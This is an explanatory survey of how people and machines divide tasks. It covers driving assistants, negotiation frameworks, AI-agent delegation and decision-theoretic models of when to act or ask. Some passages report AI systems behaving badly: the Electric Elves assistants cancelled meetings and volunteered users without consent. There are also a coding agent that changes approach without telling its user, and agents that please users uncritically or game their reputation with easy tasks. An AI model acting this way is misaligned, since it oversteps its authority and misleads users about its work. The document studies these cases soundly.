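# Passive tools, adaptive tools and cooperative assistants: how people and machines share responsibility for a task

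## Passive tools, adaptive tools and cooperative assistants

Human–machine cooperation is the study of how people and machines work together on a task. It began with aircraft, air traffic control and industrial plants, expanded to cars and robots, and now also covers AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf. Its central practical problem is function allocation, or how to divide a system's work between people and machines. For a long time, designers fixed that division before anyone used the system. Many newer machines can change the division, or their own behaviour within it, during the task, so a user may find a machine doing something that nobody asked for.

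Machines that help with a task differ in whether they change their own behaviour in response to the user or the situation, and in whether they agree such changes with the user. A passive tool acts only on the user's direct command and leaves the whole task with the user. An adaptive tool changes its own operation without agreeing the change with the user. A cooperative assistant agrees with the user who does which part of the task, and can reopen that agreement when conditions change.

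### A truck on the slip road

Suppose a car is doing 120 km/h in the right-hand lane of a motorway. A slip road joins from the right, and a truck on it is picking up speed. The truck may merge in front of the car or hold back. The car's driver plans to pull out to the left and overtake, and needs the speed to do it.

A plain speed control is a passive tool that keeps the car at 120. The driver has to notice the truck, guess what it will do, and brake or change lanes. If the driver does nothing, the car will hit the truck at the speed the driver chose. The advantage is that the driver knows exactly what the device will do.

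Adaptive cruise control measures the distance to whatever is in front. When a truck starts to cross into the lane, the car brakes to restore the gap, which is the right response given the radar data. But if the driver is checking the left mirror and moving out in front of faster traffic, the car slows when the driver needs speed. Researchers call this interference, meaning that one party's actions affect the other's goals, plans or resources, for better or worse. The driver can override the braking with the accelerator, but learns of the conflict only by feeling the car slow down.

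In a car with a cooperative assistant, the driver gets a message several seconds earlier saying that the truck will probably merge and the left lane is free. The message offers two options: the car can slow down and let the truck in, or it can hold its speed while the driver overtakes. The driver chooses to overtake by switching on the indicator, then handles the lane change while the car holds its speed and tracks the truck. If the truck accelerates harder than predicted, the driver gets a second message and can reconsider. Honda's researchers have built a working prototype of such an assistant for merging traffic.

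However, the exchange takes time and attention, and drivers have little of either at a slip road. If the truck swerves across with one second to spare, there is no time to negotiate, and a driver would want the adaptive system to brake. Any argument for cooperation must therefore be limited to situations that allow enough time and attention for it.

### Where the distinction comes from

*From Tools Towards Cooperative Assistants* (Krüger, Wiebel and Wersing, 2017) contrasts tools with assistants. It defines agents as cooperating if each adapts to the other's states and actions in a way that helps to realise a shared goal. Krüger's doctoral dissertation, *An Enactive Approach to Perceptual Augmentation in Mobility* (2022), uses the same definition. To cooperate, each agent needs a model of the other's relevant intentions, actions and plans, and can build one only if the other makes these visible.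 Cooperative assistance applies these principles to a system that supports a person. When necessary, the person and the system negotiate responsibility through the interface between them.

Krüger sets this definition beside an older, looser one by the French psychologist Jean-Michel Hoc. In Hoc's definition, two agents cooperate if each pursues goals and can interfere with the other's goals, resources or procedures, and if each tries to manage that interference to make the individual activities, or the common task if there is one, easier. Hoc did not require a shared goal, and he conceded that the symmetry between the agents may be only partial. His definition seems more useful for the truck example, where the driver wants to get past and the cruise control works to keep a distance. They would have less interference to manage if their goals already matched.

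Neither definition requires an explicit agreement about who does what. Two drivers who make way for each other at a junction come close to satisfying both. A cooperative assistant in the strict sense must also reach a division of the work that both parties know about.

Krüger describes a case similar to the truck example. A system monitors a car's blind spots and infers that the driver is about to change lane while another vehicle is alongside. The start of the manoeuvre is a late sign of the driver's intention, and the indicator is an earlier but less reliable one. Tracking the eye movements that typically precede a lane change could make the prediction both earlier and more accurate. The system could block the manoeuvre, but slowing the car briefly to let the other vehicle pass would serve both safety and the driver's plan. The system's better view to the side partly justifies intervening.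 However, the driver has the better view ahead and may judge a collision in front to be the greater danger, so the driver must be able to override the system.

The dissertation also contains a good argument against cooperation. Krüger distinguishes cooperation from substitution, in which a machine takes over a function, and augmentation, in which a machine extends what a person can perceive or do. Cooperation is the most demanding, since each party has to model the other, and in dense traffic an assistant is one more thing to keep track of. Most of the dissertation therefore concerns augmentation, using a belt that vibrates on the side from which a hazard approaches. In its main version, the belt vibrates more strongly as the time to collision shrinks. Drivers in a simulator drove more safely with it in critical motorway scenes, but a second study with milder scenes found no such improvement.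 The belt is closest to a passive tool because it leaves every action to the driver, although its signal changes with the traffic. So a cooperative assistant has to outperform both adaptive automation and well-informed drivers using simple tools.

Sendhoff and Wersing (2020), in *Cooperative Intelligence*, defend cooperation on grounds other than safety. They want to keep the human in the loop rather than aim for autonomous systems, and they appeal to the human values of retaining competences, sharing experiences and self-esteem. Their requirements for intuitive cooperation include joint goals and shared intentions. These reasons could hold even if negotiated sharing turned out no safer than the alternatives. Showing that it is safer would require separate evidence, and Wollstadt and Krüger (2022), in *Quantifying Cooperation Between Artificial Agents Using Information Theory*, remark that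 designers often simply assume cooperative behaviour is beneficial.

Their own contribution is a way to measure it. Let A₀ and A₁ be the actions of two agents and T the result. The information that the actions jointly carry about the result splits into four parts:

I(A₀, A₁; T) = shared + unique to A₀ + unique to A₁ + synergy

Synergy is the part that only the two sets of actions together provide, and Wollstadt and Krüger use it to measure the degree of cooperation. They tested this measure on two software agents collecting food in a grid world, varying the share of items that required both agents from none to all in steps of 20%. Synergy was significantly higher when the agents followed a cooperative rule than when they moved at random or each went for the nearest food, and the difference was larger when more of the food required both agents. No people took part, so the experiment validates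 the measure but does not test whether people do better with cooperative machines.

Other writers use different terms for much of this. Flemisch, Abbink and colleagues (2019), in *Joining the blunt and the pointy end of the spear*, list shared control, cooperative automation, collaborative control and other terms, which overlap a good deal and have no agreed definitions. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024) describes a "tools" school, a "teammates" school, and a third group that criticizes both, partly because talk of teammates can blur the line between people and machines. A cooperative assistant has to be able to settle a division of work and revise it, but it need not be a teammate in any rich sense.

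### Why a fixed division fails

The classic way to divide work between people and machines is to list what each does better. In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts and nine co-authors published a list of eleven such statements in a report on air traffic control. They judged people better at detecting faint signals, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long ago, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. They judged machines better at responding quickly and forcefully, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly, reasoning deductively, computing, and doing many things at once. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, count the list as a theory of function allocation that meets the criteria philosophers of science use to appraise theories. According to *Intuitive Programming,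 Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), robot engineers long divided work in a similar way, typically giving people the tasks that needed judgement or flexibility and robots the repetitive, precise or dangerous ones.

The list compares people in general with machines in general, and the machines were those of 1951. At the slip road, the comparison has to be between this driver and this car in the next five seconds, and it has to include resources (time, information, equipment) as well as skill. By the list, the driver should always judge whether the truck will merge and the car should always do the braking. But a driver stuck behind a tall van cannot see the slip road, while the car may have the truck's position by radio. A minute later the van has gone, mud covers the car's sensor, and the driver can see the truck's indicator flashing. The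 driver is now the better judge, although the general abilities of drivers and cars are the same as before. Even an accurate list would miss this change, because it ranks average skill, and the better judge at the slip road depends on who can see what.

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank offered a finer scale in 1978, in a report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. Their ten levels of automation run from a person who does everything to a computer that decides and acts without regard to the person. In between, the computer suggests options, acts once the person approves one, or gives the person a limited time to veto its action. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens added that a system can have different levels of automation for four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the truck case these are detecting the truck,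 predicting that it will merge, deciding to brake and braking. A designer could automate the first two heavily and leave the third to the driver.

That is more precise, but the scale measures how much the machine does. It gives no procedure for the driver and the car to move from one level to another on the road. Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues, whom Krüger cites with approval, go further. They argue that levels of automation are often a poor guide for development, because automation changes the person's job instead of simply removing parts of it.

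The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had made the best-known version of that point in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Taking away the easy parts of a job, she wrote, "can make the difficult parts of the human operator's task more difficult". An operator who no longer does the routine work loses practice and loses track of the situation, but must still step in when something unusual happens. Adaptive cruise control, for example, relieves the driver of keeping a distance but adds the duties of watching whether conditions still suit the system and taking over when they do not. The studies that Krüger reviews found that drivers using it reacted late to critical events but had a lower workload. Their results differ on whether drivers become less aware of the traffic, and one study found a loss of awareness only among drivers who were also busy with something other than driving. The risk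 is therefore well established, but its size in ordinary driving is less clear.

Cooperative assistants can also weaken their users' skills. Krüger describes an assistant for turning left at a junction that watches traffic from the right and announces gaps while the driver watches the left. Because the system takes over watching the right, the driver may lose skill at it. Krüger suggests that having to check each announced gap could be enough to counteract this effect. This is plausible but still a conjecture.

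### Who may change the division

If no fixed division of work between person and machine is adequate, one of them has to change it during the task. In adaptive automation the machine decides when to do so, while in adaptable automation the person decides. An adaptive car takes over lane-keeping when a camera detects the driver's eyelids drooping, and an adaptable car does so when the driver presses a button. Drivers who press a button know that the car has taken over, but they have to notice the problem and act on it while tired or overloaded. Automatic takeover removes that effort but may surprise the driver.

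Adaptive automation is a narrower idea than an adaptive tool because it changes how work is divided between the person and the machine. The cruise control that brakes for the truck is an adaptive tool, but the division stays fixed, with the car controlling distance and the driver steering. Unlike both, a cooperative assistant lets either party propose a change to the division, which takes effect once both have accepted it.

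Authority determines whether a party may make such a change. It is distinct from both ability and responsibility. Responsibility has two senses. Task responsibility is a duty, assigned beforehand, to see that part of the task gets done. Accountability is having to answer for the result afterwards. Say the driver and the car have agreed that the car will keep its distance from the truck while the driver watches the left lane. The car now has task responsibility for the distance. If it brakes too late and clips the trailer, a person or a company will have to answer for it, because a braking controller cannot pay damages or lose its licence. A driver can therefore remain accountable for a part of the task they have agreed to stop watching. Good agreements try to avoid this gap, and at a minimum they give nobody a duty without the ability and authority to carry it out.

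### One product, several kinds

Few products belong wholly to one kind. In *Shift and Blend*, Rozendaal, van Beek and colleagues (2020) treat computing artefacts as hybrids on a spectrum between tool and agent, and Krüger finds substitution, cooperation and augmentation mixed within single systems. The same car may have a plain speed limiter, an adaptive cruise control and a merging assistant, so each function has to be classified separately.

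A present-day AI agent that writes software can act as a passive tool, an adaptive tool or a cooperative assistant. When the user tells it to rename a file and it does so, it is a passive tool. When a test fails and it switches to another approach without telling the user, it is an adaptive tool. Before a change to a live database, it may propose that it write and test the script and that the user run the final step, because only the user has the password and knows when customers are offline. If testing then reveals a problem and the agent raises the division of work again, it is acting as a cooperative assistant. Asking only for permission does not make it one, because the user can accept or refuse the plan without the two having settled who is better placed to do each part. Such a request corresponds to the middle of Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

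## What a machine needs in order to negotiate a task

A machine that only asks for permission does not settle whether it or its user is better placed to do each part of a task. To settle that with the user, the machine must be competent at the work and have some record of the user's goals, what each of them can currently do, and what each is allowed to do. Psychologists and engineers worked out most of these requirements by studying air traffic controllers, pilots and drivers, and recent proposals for AI agents reuse much of that work.

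### Managing interference

The interference that each party must manage under Hoc's definition can be good or bad. *Cooperation between drivers and automation*, which applies Hoc's framework to cars, counts mutual control, in which each party checks the other, as positive interference and conflict as negative. A lane-keeping system that tugs at the wheel helps when a tired driver drifts towards the verge, but the same tug gets in the way when the driver has left the lane on purpose to give a cyclist more room. The car can distinguish the two cases only if it has information about the driver's intention, such as an indicator signal or the direction of the driver's gaze. The paper suggests, as a direction for research rather than a finding, that poor communication between driver and car underlies many of the psychological problems of in-car automation.

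Hoc described three levels of cooperation, which differ mainly in how far ahead the parties look. At the level of action, they detect and resolve interference within seconds, as when a driver presses the accelerator because the cruise control has braked at the wrong moment. At the level of planning, they maintain a common frame of reference, which is a shared understanding of the situation, the goals, the plan and who does what. The message that lets a driver choose between yielding to a merging truck and overtaking it is an example. At the slowest level, meta-cooperation, the parties develop models of themselves and of each other. Over many trips, the driver learns that this car brakes late for motorcycles, and the car records that this driver usually prefers to overtake. Flemisch and colleagues similarly divide cooperation into operational, tactical and strategic layers, and add a layer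 for communication about the cooperation itself.

Work at the slower levels reduces the work needed at the faster ones. Air traffic controllers and the crews of two-seat fighter aircraft often have little time to talk. Studies of both groups found that they used that time mainly to recall and confirm the plan, the allocation of tasks and the decisions at key points, before anyone had to act. This suggests a way to partly overcome the lack of time at a slip road. A driver and a car cannot negotiate when they have only one second, but they can agree before the trip that the car will brake on its own whenever a collision is less than, say, two seconds away.

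How much a machine needs to model its partner is debatable. In her dissertation, *Human-Machine Co-Learning*, van Zoelen defends the proposition that an AI system needs no formal model of its human partner to adapt properly to that partner. She also proposes that successful learning by both sides requires a common representation of how they collaborate. These propositions are compatible if the important model is of the joint work rather than the person. For example, a robot can agree to carry the heavy boxes without a model of its partner's mind, as long as it keeps a record of who is responsible for them.

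### Know-how and know-how-to-cooperate

French researchers draw a related distinction between know-how and know-how-to-cooperate (*savoir-coopérer*). *Toward Cooperative and Human Error-Tolerant Systems*, by Millot and Vanderhaegen, defines know-how as the ability to solve problems and carry out tasks alone, and know-how-to-cooperate as the ability to manage interference between goals and make the other party's goals easier to reach. A navigation program that finds the fastest route has know-how. It would show know-how-to-cooperate if it could also detect that the driver had left the route on purpose, stop repeating the old instruction, and offer a new route past the petrol station the driver was heading for. The paper adds a "need to cooperate", which depends on whether a party has enough knowledge and capacity to do the task alone, and on motivation, including self-confidence and trust.

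A machine with both kinds of know-how still needs a suitable organisation around it. *An attempt for generic concepts toward human-machine cooperation* draws this condition from earlier work on air traffic control. In a vertical organisation, the person makes every decision and asks the machine for advice. In a horizontal one, person and machine have equal rank, and a task allocator, which somebody has to run, distributes the work between them.

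An experiment at the University of Valenciennes, on a simulator called SPECTRA, compared two ways of dividing air traffic conflicts between controllers and software. Fifteen people, nine of them experts, controlled heavy simulated traffic containing 54 conflicts, in which aircraft were about to come too close to each other. The software could detect every conflict but resolve only those between two aircraft. The controllers worked first without the software, then with it while allocating the conflicts themselves, and then while it allocated them based on an estimate of task demand. Controllers could revise their own allocations but not the software's. They detected and correctly handled 73% of their conflicts without help, 85% when they allocated the conflicts, and 92% when the software did.

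This result doesn't fit the expectation that the safest arrangement gives the person a say. But neither arrangement involved negotiation, since one party ran the allocator alone each time. The controllers who did their own allocating also had an extra job in heavy traffic, which may explain part of the gap. The percentages cover only the conflicts assigned to the controllers, so they partly reflect which conflicts went to the software. A later project, AMANDA, came closer to negotiation by giving controllers and software a common workspace that displayed the problems they had to solve together. Millot and Vanderhaegen report that it made interference easier to manage, but give no comparable figures.

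### A negotiation, step by step

In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) turn such ideas into three requirements that engineers can implement. Observability means that each party makes the relevant parts of its status, and of its knowledge of the task and surroundings, visible to the other. Predictability means that each acts regularly enough for the other to rely on it when planning. Directability means that each can influence what the other does, through an order, a suggestion or a warning. All three apply to both parties, so the machine must also be able to read the person's signals and sometimes steer the person. Designers should provide enough of each to support the joint work, but too much information can be as harmful as too little.

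Suppose a person and a wheeled robot have to move the contents of an office kitchen into a van by four o'clock. The robot can navigate the building without help and lift 50 pounds (about 23 kg), but it sometimes confuses one mug with another and cannot open doors. Together, the accounts above imply seven steps.

The person and the robot begin by stating the goal. The person wants everything in the van by four, except the mugs with names on them. The robot has to represent the goal, the deadline and the exception, and repeat them in a form the person can check, so that they can catch any misunderstanding before anyone packs a crate. It should also reveal any goal of its own that could interfere, such as a programmed return to its charger when the battery runs low.

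Next, they compare abilities and resources. Johnson and colleagues define capacity broadly enough to include energy and time as well as skill, so a strong robot with a flat battery lacks the capacity to lift. Their method breaks a job into parts and gives each party a colour for each part, as the performer or as a supporter. For the kitchen, the ratings might look like this:

| Part of the job | Robot as performer | Person as supporter |
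|---|---|---|
| Drive to the van and back | Green: can do it alone | Green: can point out a quicker way |
| Pick out the right mugs | Yellow: not fully reliable | Yellow: can check doubtful ones |
| Carry a crate weighing over 50 pounds | Orange: can bear only part of the weight | Orange: has to take the other end |
| Open a door | Red: cannot do it | Has to do it instead |

The orange row is a hard dependency because the crate can't be moved without help. The green and yellow rows are soft dependencies because the robot could manage alone, but the pair would do better together. A list of what people and robots are generally good at would miss most of this because it doesn't show where one could help the other. Rating the person is the difficult part for a machine. In *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Rauffet (2021) combines physiological and behavioural data to classify an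 operator's mental workload. For moving a kitchen, it would be simpler to ask the person about physical limits, such as a bad back.

One of them then proposes a division of the work. For example, the robot takes the light crates, the person deals with the doors and the mugs, and they carry the heavy crates together. A useful proposal includes more than the division. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) took one of Sheridan and Verplank's levels of automation and listed what each party needs from the other at each point. A person who has to approve an action needs the reasoning behind it and the machine's level of confidence, while the machine needs the person's approval, preferences and any constraints. They also point out that whoever draws up the options has power over the outcome. If the robot has already ruled out the plan in which a colleague helps,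 the person has fewer options than it seems.

When one party proposes a plan, the other accepts or objects. Both the person and the robot should be able to object to one part without rejecting the whole plan. If the person assigns the robot a 60-pound crate, it should refuse to carry it alone and offer to take one end. Rothfuß (2022), in *Human-Machine Cooperative Decision Making*, models such an exchange mathematically in two ways. In the first model, each party assigns a utility to every option and offers only options that meet its current target, which falls at a certain concession rate as the deadline approaches. The second treats the disagreement as a war of attrition, in which each party loses by holding out and the exchange lasts until one yields. For either kind of exchange, a machine has to represent how much it would lose by giving way and estimate how much the person would lose.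 Deciding whether to negotiate at all requires a separate calculation.

Once they agree, they have to confirm each handover. When two pilots swap control, one announces taking over and the other acknowledges it. HAVEit, a European research project on highly automated cars and trucks, applied the same principle. The car gave up control only when it had clear evidence that the driver had taken over, which could be hands on the wheel, a force on the wheel or a pedal, or the press of a button. If the driver did not respond to escalating alarms, the car brought itself to a safe stop and stayed there. Confirming the handover protects against a control deficit, in which each party acts as if the other is in control. The opposite error, a control surplus in which both try to steer, is unpleasant but easier to correct. Similarly, the robot should keep its grip on a crate until it senses that the person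 is bearing the weight.

While they work, the robot and the person monitor both the task and each other. The robot has to compare actual progress with the plan and report differences that affect the person, such as a queue at the lift. Their agreement also gives them new things to monitor. In an example from Johnson and colleagues, a blind person depends on a guide dog to find the way, and so also has to control where the dog goes. Similarly, a robot that relies on the person to open doors has to keep track of where the person is.

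Finally, the person and the robot renegotiate when the terms no longer fit. If the battery drains faster than expected, the robot should report that it can make four more trips instead of ten, and propose that the person take the crates nearest the van. To work out which parts of the original division the change affects, it must have kept the reasons for that division as well as the result. If the robot's arm fails while the two are holding a crate, they can't stop to negotiate, so they need a fallback they agreed on beforehand, such as lowering the crate to the floor.

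Johnson and colleagues illustrate their method with their entry in the DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge, a contest held in simulation among 26 teams from eight countries. Their entry shows that engineers can use the method on a demanding problem, but it is weak evidence that the method makes the work safer, because the teams differed in many other ways.

### Matching ability, authority and responsibility

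An agreed division gives each party authority and responsibility as well as work. Researchers who drew on the HAVEit vehicles proposed a rule for keeping these in proportion. For each party, and for the share of control it has:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

A person or machine should have permission to do only what they are able to do, and a duty to do only what they are both able and permitted to do. Ability includes resources such as time, so it can change from one second to the next. The authority to control something is also separate from the authority to change who controls it. For example, a car might have permission to steer but not to decide when it starts steering.

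They draw these quantities on a horizontal scale that runs from fully manual to fully automatic control, with the person's and machine's shares adding up to 100%. A bar above the scale shows which splits the person can handle, and a bar below shows which the machine can handle. Smaller bars mark the splits the designers permit. Solid arrows show who may change the current split, and dashed arrows show who may only propose a change.

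In one of their cases, the person can cope with any split, but the machine needs the person to keep at least 20% of the control, so the machine's ability is capped at 80%. A mode that gave the machine 70% would be acceptable. A mode that gave it 95% would break the rule, even if it performed well on a quiet road, because its authority would exceed its ability by 15 points. Both sides can be limited at once. In a second case, set in difficult driving conditions, the person needs substantial help, and the only workable splits leave the person with between 20% and 40% of the control.

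Suppose that a car controls its speed, distance and lane, and that the driver has agreed to watch only for traffic from the left. The driver may override the car at any time, and the manual makes the driver responsible for everything that happens. Formally, the driver has 100% of the authority and 100% of the responsibility. But a driver who is looking left can affect perhaps a fifth of what the car does in the next two seconds, so ability is only 20% and the assignment fails the rule. The designers could raise the driver's ability by giving a warning early enough for the driver to look back and act. Moving most of the responsibility to the manufacturer would be fairer to the driver but would not be enough on its own, because the driver's authority to override would still exceed the driver's ability. The percentages are notional, since people rarely assign exact shares of responsibility before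 an accident, and how much responsibility a person really has or feels must be measured. The exercise can still show when an agreement blames one party for work it gave to the other.

HAVEit's designers knowingly broke the rule in one situation. In an emergency that left the driver too little time to react, the car could take full control, but the driver kept the authority to take it back because the law required that a driver could always override the machine. The rule assumes that somebody has estimated each party's ability correctly, and the override also protects against errors in that estimate. For example, a car may classify a driver as too slow when the driver has seen something that the sensors missed.

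Outside emergencies, the car had little authority to change how the task was divided. It could start a handover to the driver when conditions exceeded its ability or when it detected drowsiness or distraction, and it could raise the level of automation if the driver ignored a request to take over. Otherwise, it could only propose a change. Drivers in the project's tests understood and accepted the handovers the car started because of drowsiness, which is encouraging for the design but doesn't show that it reduces crashes.

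### Delegation to AI agents

The same quantities reappear in a Google DeepMind proposal, *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026). The paper defines delegation as a series of decisions about allocating a task that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability, and clarifies roles, boundaries and intent. Either side may be a person or an AI system, so the framework also covers an AI agent that hands work to a person. It must also handle chains of delegation, in which a user may give a job to one agent that passes part of it to a second agent the user has never heard of.

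Much of the framework proposed by Tomašev and colleagues follows the steps of the kitchen move, with contracts in place of conversation. Agents that use language models can discuss the specification and its constraints before either side commits. The contract should protect both parties by providing compensation if the task is cancelled and allowing renegotiation after unforeseen events. The parties also agree in advance how often the agent reports and who inspects the work. Nobody should delegate a part of the task unless somebody can check the result, a condition that the older accounts mostly lack. If a part is too subjective or complex to check, the delegator splits it further.

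In their scheme, authority shrinks as it moves down a chain. An agent that passes on part of a job hands over only the permissions that part requires, perhaps access to a few rows of a database instead of all of it. For high-stakes work, permissions last only as long as the task and may need a person's approval. Agents with a good record get more freedom, but a sudden drop in an agent's reputation cancels its permissions along the whole chain. Software thus enforces the limit on authority, using past performance to estimate ability. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate can be wrong because an agent can build a good record by accepting only easy tasks.

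Accountability is harder to pass along. If one agent delegates to a second, which delegates to a third, the user may be unable to inspect the third. Tomašev and colleagues propose that the second agent check the third's work and sign a report on it, while the first checks how well the second monitors the third. A signed report makes it easier to find where a failure began, but it doesn't by itself determine who pays for the damage.

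Tomašev and colleagues expect AI agents to have trouble objecting when they should. The term "authority gradient" comes from aviation, where large differences in rank can keep a junior pilot from challenging a senior one. An AI agent trained to follow instructions and please its user may likewise accept a task that it should question. In a long chain of agents, each can pass on a slightly mistaken request because it breaks no explicit rule. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want agents to challenge ambiguous requests, or ask a person to verify them, even when the requests look safe.

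Renegotiation begins when the user changes the goal, a service goes down, the agent overspends, or an intermediate result fails a check. The response depends mainly on whether the failed step can be undone. A reversible failure can lead to automatic reassignment, while a failure in critical and irreversible work should stop the task or bring in a person. Renegotiating too readily also causes harm, because a task can pass back and forth between two barely qualified agents, and the proposal includes waiting periods to prevent this. It also exempts short, predictable tasks with little at stake, which the delegator should simply get done because negotiating and checking them would take more effort than they are worth.

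Tomašev and colleagues propose this design but report no experiment in which people or agents worked under it. Each part is plausible on its own, but readers can't yet tell from the paper how often the negotiations would prevent an error and how often they would only add delay.

### Recognising cooperation from the outside

To test such designs, researchers need a way to tell whether two parties are cooperating. Wollstadt and Krüger measure synergy, the information about a result that two agents' actions provide only when taken together. Their measure rests on a definition of cooperation close to Hoc's, coordinated activity on interdependent subtasks in which each agent makes the other's actions easier.

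Suppose two agents each push or rest at random, with equal probability, and a heavy crate moves only if both push. An observer who sees both actions knows whether the crate moves, which is 0.81 bits of information. Seeing either action alone gives 0.31 bits. Because the two agents are interchangeable, those 0.31 bits count as shared between them under the measure, and the remaining 0.5 bits are synergy.

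The cooperative agents in Wollstadt and Krüger's foraging simulation followed a shared rule instead of negotiating. Each agent and food item had a level, and agents could collect an item only if their levels, alone or added together, were high enough. The rule sent the cooperative agents to the food closest to the centre of the group that their combined levels allowed them to collect. Their high synergy therefore reflects good coordination without any agreement between them.

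The measure can also give a high score when there is no cooperation. Suppose a staircase lamp has one switch at the top and another at the bottom, and two people flip them at random without regard to each other. An observer can't tell from one switch whether the lamp is on, but can tell from both, so the synergy is one bit, twice the score of the pair moving the crate. Synergy shows that a result depends on a combination of actions. To find out whether anyone managed the interference, a researcher also has to look at what the parties knew of each other's goals and whether they adjusted to them.

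### Can a machine commit itself?

A philosophical objection to all talk of negotiating with machines is that a machine cannot commit itself to anything. An agreement is worth something because the parties commit themselves to it, but a machine does whatever its program and latest input produce. On this view, a user who treats its output as a promise misunderstands the machine and may rely on it at the wrong moment.

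The usual standard for commitment comes from the American philosopher Michael Bratman. Cila (2022), in *Designing Human-Agent Collaborations*, explains it with two flatmates who clean their living room. Each is committed to the joint activity, responds to what the other intends and does, and is prepared to help the other. Their plans also have to mesh. If one insists on ecological cleaning products and the other on the cheap ones under the sink, they are not yet cleaning together. If one vacuums in the morning and the other mops in the evening, with no contact in between, Bratman calls this prepackaged cooperation, and it does not meet his standard. A fixed division of work between a person and a machine would not meet it either, even if the machine had a mind.

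Machines come closest to satisfying Bratman's account of joint action. Schmidt and Loidolt (2023), in *Interacting with Machines*, note that robotics researchers favour it because it defines joint action by the content of the parties' intentions: a common goal, plans to pursue it, and knowledge of each other's plans. A computer can represent all of these. The objection has more force if it relies on the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, for whom the parties to a joint action make a joint commitment and owe it to each other to do their parts. Schmidt and Loidolt doubt that anything without subjective experience can do this, and think that a machine would only imitate the outward signs. They accept a weak form of partnership with machines that pursue a goal set by people, and reserve the strong form for conscious beings whom one can treat as ends in themselves. They are not entirely consistent,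 since they deny at one point that working with a machine involves joint commitments, but at another call such commitments necessary for collaboration and suggest that AI can model them.

Dividing a task requires much less than the strong form. According to Cila, a committed party in practice takes on nothing that conflicts with the joint plan, makes a new plan if something goes wrong, and avoids competing for the same resources. A robot that has agreed to carry crates until four should therefore turn down another job at half past three, or at least raise the clash with the person first. Engineers can build and test that behaviour. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (2004) describes a similar minimum, the "basic compact", an often tacit agreement to support coordination and repair misunderstandings. This is consistent with Schmidt and Loidolt's own advice that people should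 assess a machine's reliability, which they can measure, and keep the word "trust" for conscious partners. A record of how often the robot has kept its agreements is more useful to the person working with it than a view on whether it meant them.

So the objection is a reason not to call the machine a partner in the full sense, but it has little bearing on the negotiation of tasks. It does identify a real weakness. A flatmate who can no longer do the mopping will usually feel obliged to say so, but a car feels no such obligation to a driver who agreed with it the day before on how to divide the work. If the manufacturer's overnight update changes how the car brakes, the driver will hear about it only if somebody at the manufacturer decided that the car should report it.

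## Formal models of when a machine should act, ask or hand over

A machine that can negotiate also has to decide when negotiating is worthwhile. People would find it very annoying if a mail program asked before filing each message, and worse if it cancelled meetings without asking. Since the late 1990s, researchers have built mathematical models for weighing the disruption of a question against the harm of a mistake. Most of these models cover much less than the kitchen move, dealing only with a single decision that the machine can make itself, leave to the person, or ask about first.

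### Acting, asking or staying silent

One of the simplest rules comes from Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), which derived it for LookOut, a program that ran on top of Microsoft's Outlook mail software. When a message seemed to propose a meeting, LookOut could open the calendar and draft an appointment. It used a classifier trained on about 1,000 earlier messages to estimate, from the words of the message, the probability p that the user wanted this.

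The rule also needs a value for each possible outcome. Suppose they are as follows:

| | User wants the action | User does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | −3 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 |
| Ask first | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Asking is slightly worse than acting when the user wants the action, because the question interrupts. It is much better than acting when the user doesn't. Weighting each value by its probability gives the expected utility of each option:

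act: p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

do nothing: 1 − p

ask: 0.8p + 0.6(1 − p) = 0.6 + 0.2p

The machine should choose the option with the highest value. Doing nothing and asking are equally good when 1 − p = 0.6 + 0.2p, which gives p = 1/3. Asking and acting are equally good when 0.6 + 0.2p = 4p − 3, which gives p ≈ 0.95. So the machine should do nothing when p is below about 0.33, ask when p is between 0.33 and 0.95, and act when p is higher. Without the option of asking, it would switch from doing nothing to acting at p = 0.8. Asking helps most at that point, where its value is 0.76 and the other two options each have a value of 0.2.

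These thresholds change with the user's attention. If the user is on the phone and a question reduces the utility of asking by a further 0.4, the range for asking shrinks to between 0.67 and 0.84. Once the further reduction exceeds 0.56, asking is never the best option, and the machine must choose between acting and staying silent. This applies to the driver at the slip road with one second to spare. Horvitz points out that the other values change too. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on another task, which raises the threshold for acting. A user in a hurry loses more if help doesn't come, which lowers the threshold.

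LookOut implemented much of this. Users could enter their own values or set the two thresholds directly. If a user ignored a question, the program waited for a time that depended on p, then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. When it could not work out the date of a meeting, it opened the calendar at a likely week instead of guessing a day. Horvitz describes the design but reports no trial of whether people did better with it.

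### Users who may not answer

Horvitz's rule gives a question a fixed value, but a user may answer it in a minute, tomorrow or never. Researchers at the University of Southern California ran into this problem in 2000 with Electric Elves, a system that gave each member of their group a software assistant named Friday. Friday rescheduled meetings, volunteered its user for presentations and ordered lunch. The first version learned from the user's past choices what to do and when to leave a decision to the user. When it left a decision to the user, it waited indefinitely for an answer, while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The developers then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday acted on its own.

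*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes what followed. Tambe's Friday cancelled his meeting with the division director because it had generalized too broadly from its examples. Pynadath's cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out. Another Friday postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. Tambe's also volunteered him for a presentation he was unwilling to give. The time limit ended the waiting but forced Friday into bad decisions.

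Their remedy was the transfer-of-control strategy, a sequence of moves planned in advance. In their notation, H(5)A means that the human has five minutes to decide before the agent does. D stands for a move that buys time, such as delaying a meeting by 15 minutes. In HDHA, the agent asks the human, postpones the meeting, gives the human more time, and then acts.

To compare strategies, Scerri and colleagues calculate what each is worth on average. For a plain request to the user, this is

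EU = ∫ P(t) [Q(t) − W(t)] dt

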